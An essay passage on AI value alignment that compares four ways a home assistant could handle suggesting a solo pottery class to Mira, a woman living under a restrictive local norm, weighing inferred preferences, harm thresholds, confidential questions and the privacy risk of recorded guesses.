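Suppose Mira has a home assistant that suggests things to do and arranges transport. It finds a free pottery class across town on Thursday, when none of her relatives can go with her. Its designers could have built it in at least four ways.

The simplest design copies Mira's behaviour. The assistant has never known her to go out alone, so it doesn't mention the class. This exposes her to no new danger, and it suits her if she has always disliked going out alone. If she hasn't, it narrows her options more than the norm does, without her knowing, since even a strict town may allow her to know about the class. It may also keep narrowing them after the norm has weakened. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that preference training, in which a model learns from people's comparisons of its answers, captures preferences only as they were when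 developers collected the data. An assistant that learned from Mira's past could have the same problem.

In the second design, the assistant follows the norm but doesn't record it as one of her values. It looks for a class on a day when her brother is free, and would stop requiring that someone accompany her if she moved somewhere without that rule. But on Thursday it still enforces the norm. It may also be wrong about her values. If she stays in out of religious conviction, she could be offended to find, after moving, that the assistant had always treated her faith as an inconvenient local rule.

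The third design treats both explanations as possible and compares how bad each mistake would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that hearing about the class is worth 5 units to Mira if she would like to go alone, and annoys her, a harm of 1 unit, if she wouldn't. The assistant should mention the class if it thinks there is more than a 17 per cent chance that she would like to go. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a relative sees the message and punishes her, a harm of 20 units. The threshold rises to 33 per cent. If the punishment would be a harm of 100 units, the assistant should not mention the class, however sure it is that she would like to go.

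This design comes closest to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant, which doesn't claim to be certain about what a person wants or assume without good reason that preferences in one context apply in another. But as the table of Mira's three histories showed, watching her will never settle the question. The assistant has to get its probabilities from another source, such as surveys of women in her town, which may be a poor guide to what one woman wants.

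The fourth design asks her in confidence. It could ask whether she would enjoy the class and, separately, whether she thinks it would be wrong to go alone. Her answers would identify the woman who feels guilty and might reveal a partly absorbed norm like Vasanti's. They can't distinguish a woman who learned to dislike going out from one who always disliked it, since both would honestly say no. This design is also the most likely to expose a dissenter. Mira's husband may have bought the assistant and may control the account, and somebody may overhear the question. Even if nobody does, a sudden run of suggestions for evenings out would reveal her answer.

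Researchers have ways of protecting people who answer sensitive questions, but these are less useful to an assistant. The list experiment in Saudi Arabia concealed each man's opinion and revealed only an average, whereas the assistant needs to know about Mira. In another method, randomised response, she would secretly toss a coin, say yes if it landed heads and tell the truth if it landed tails. If the assistant had started with a 30 per cent chance that she wanted to go out alone, a yes would raise it only to 46 per cent, so she could plausibly say the coin had landed heads. An angry father might not accept that explanation, and asking her repeatedly would gradually reveal the truth.

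Recording a guess can be as dangerous as recording an answer. An entry that gives a 70 per cent chance that Mira secretly wants to go out alone could get her punished, possibly for a wish she doesn't have. The second design has a similar weakness, because a note that the norm isn't her own value reads like an accusation to anyone who thinks it should be.

The third design is the best default if it doesn't single Mira out. The assistant could show every user in town the same list of classes, with the same transport options, so the pottery class appearing on her list would reveal nothing about her. It could let her decide whether to bring up going alone, and delete both her answer and its own guesses afterwards. Deleting them would make the assistant somewhat less useful to her, but would leave no record for anyone in the house to find.
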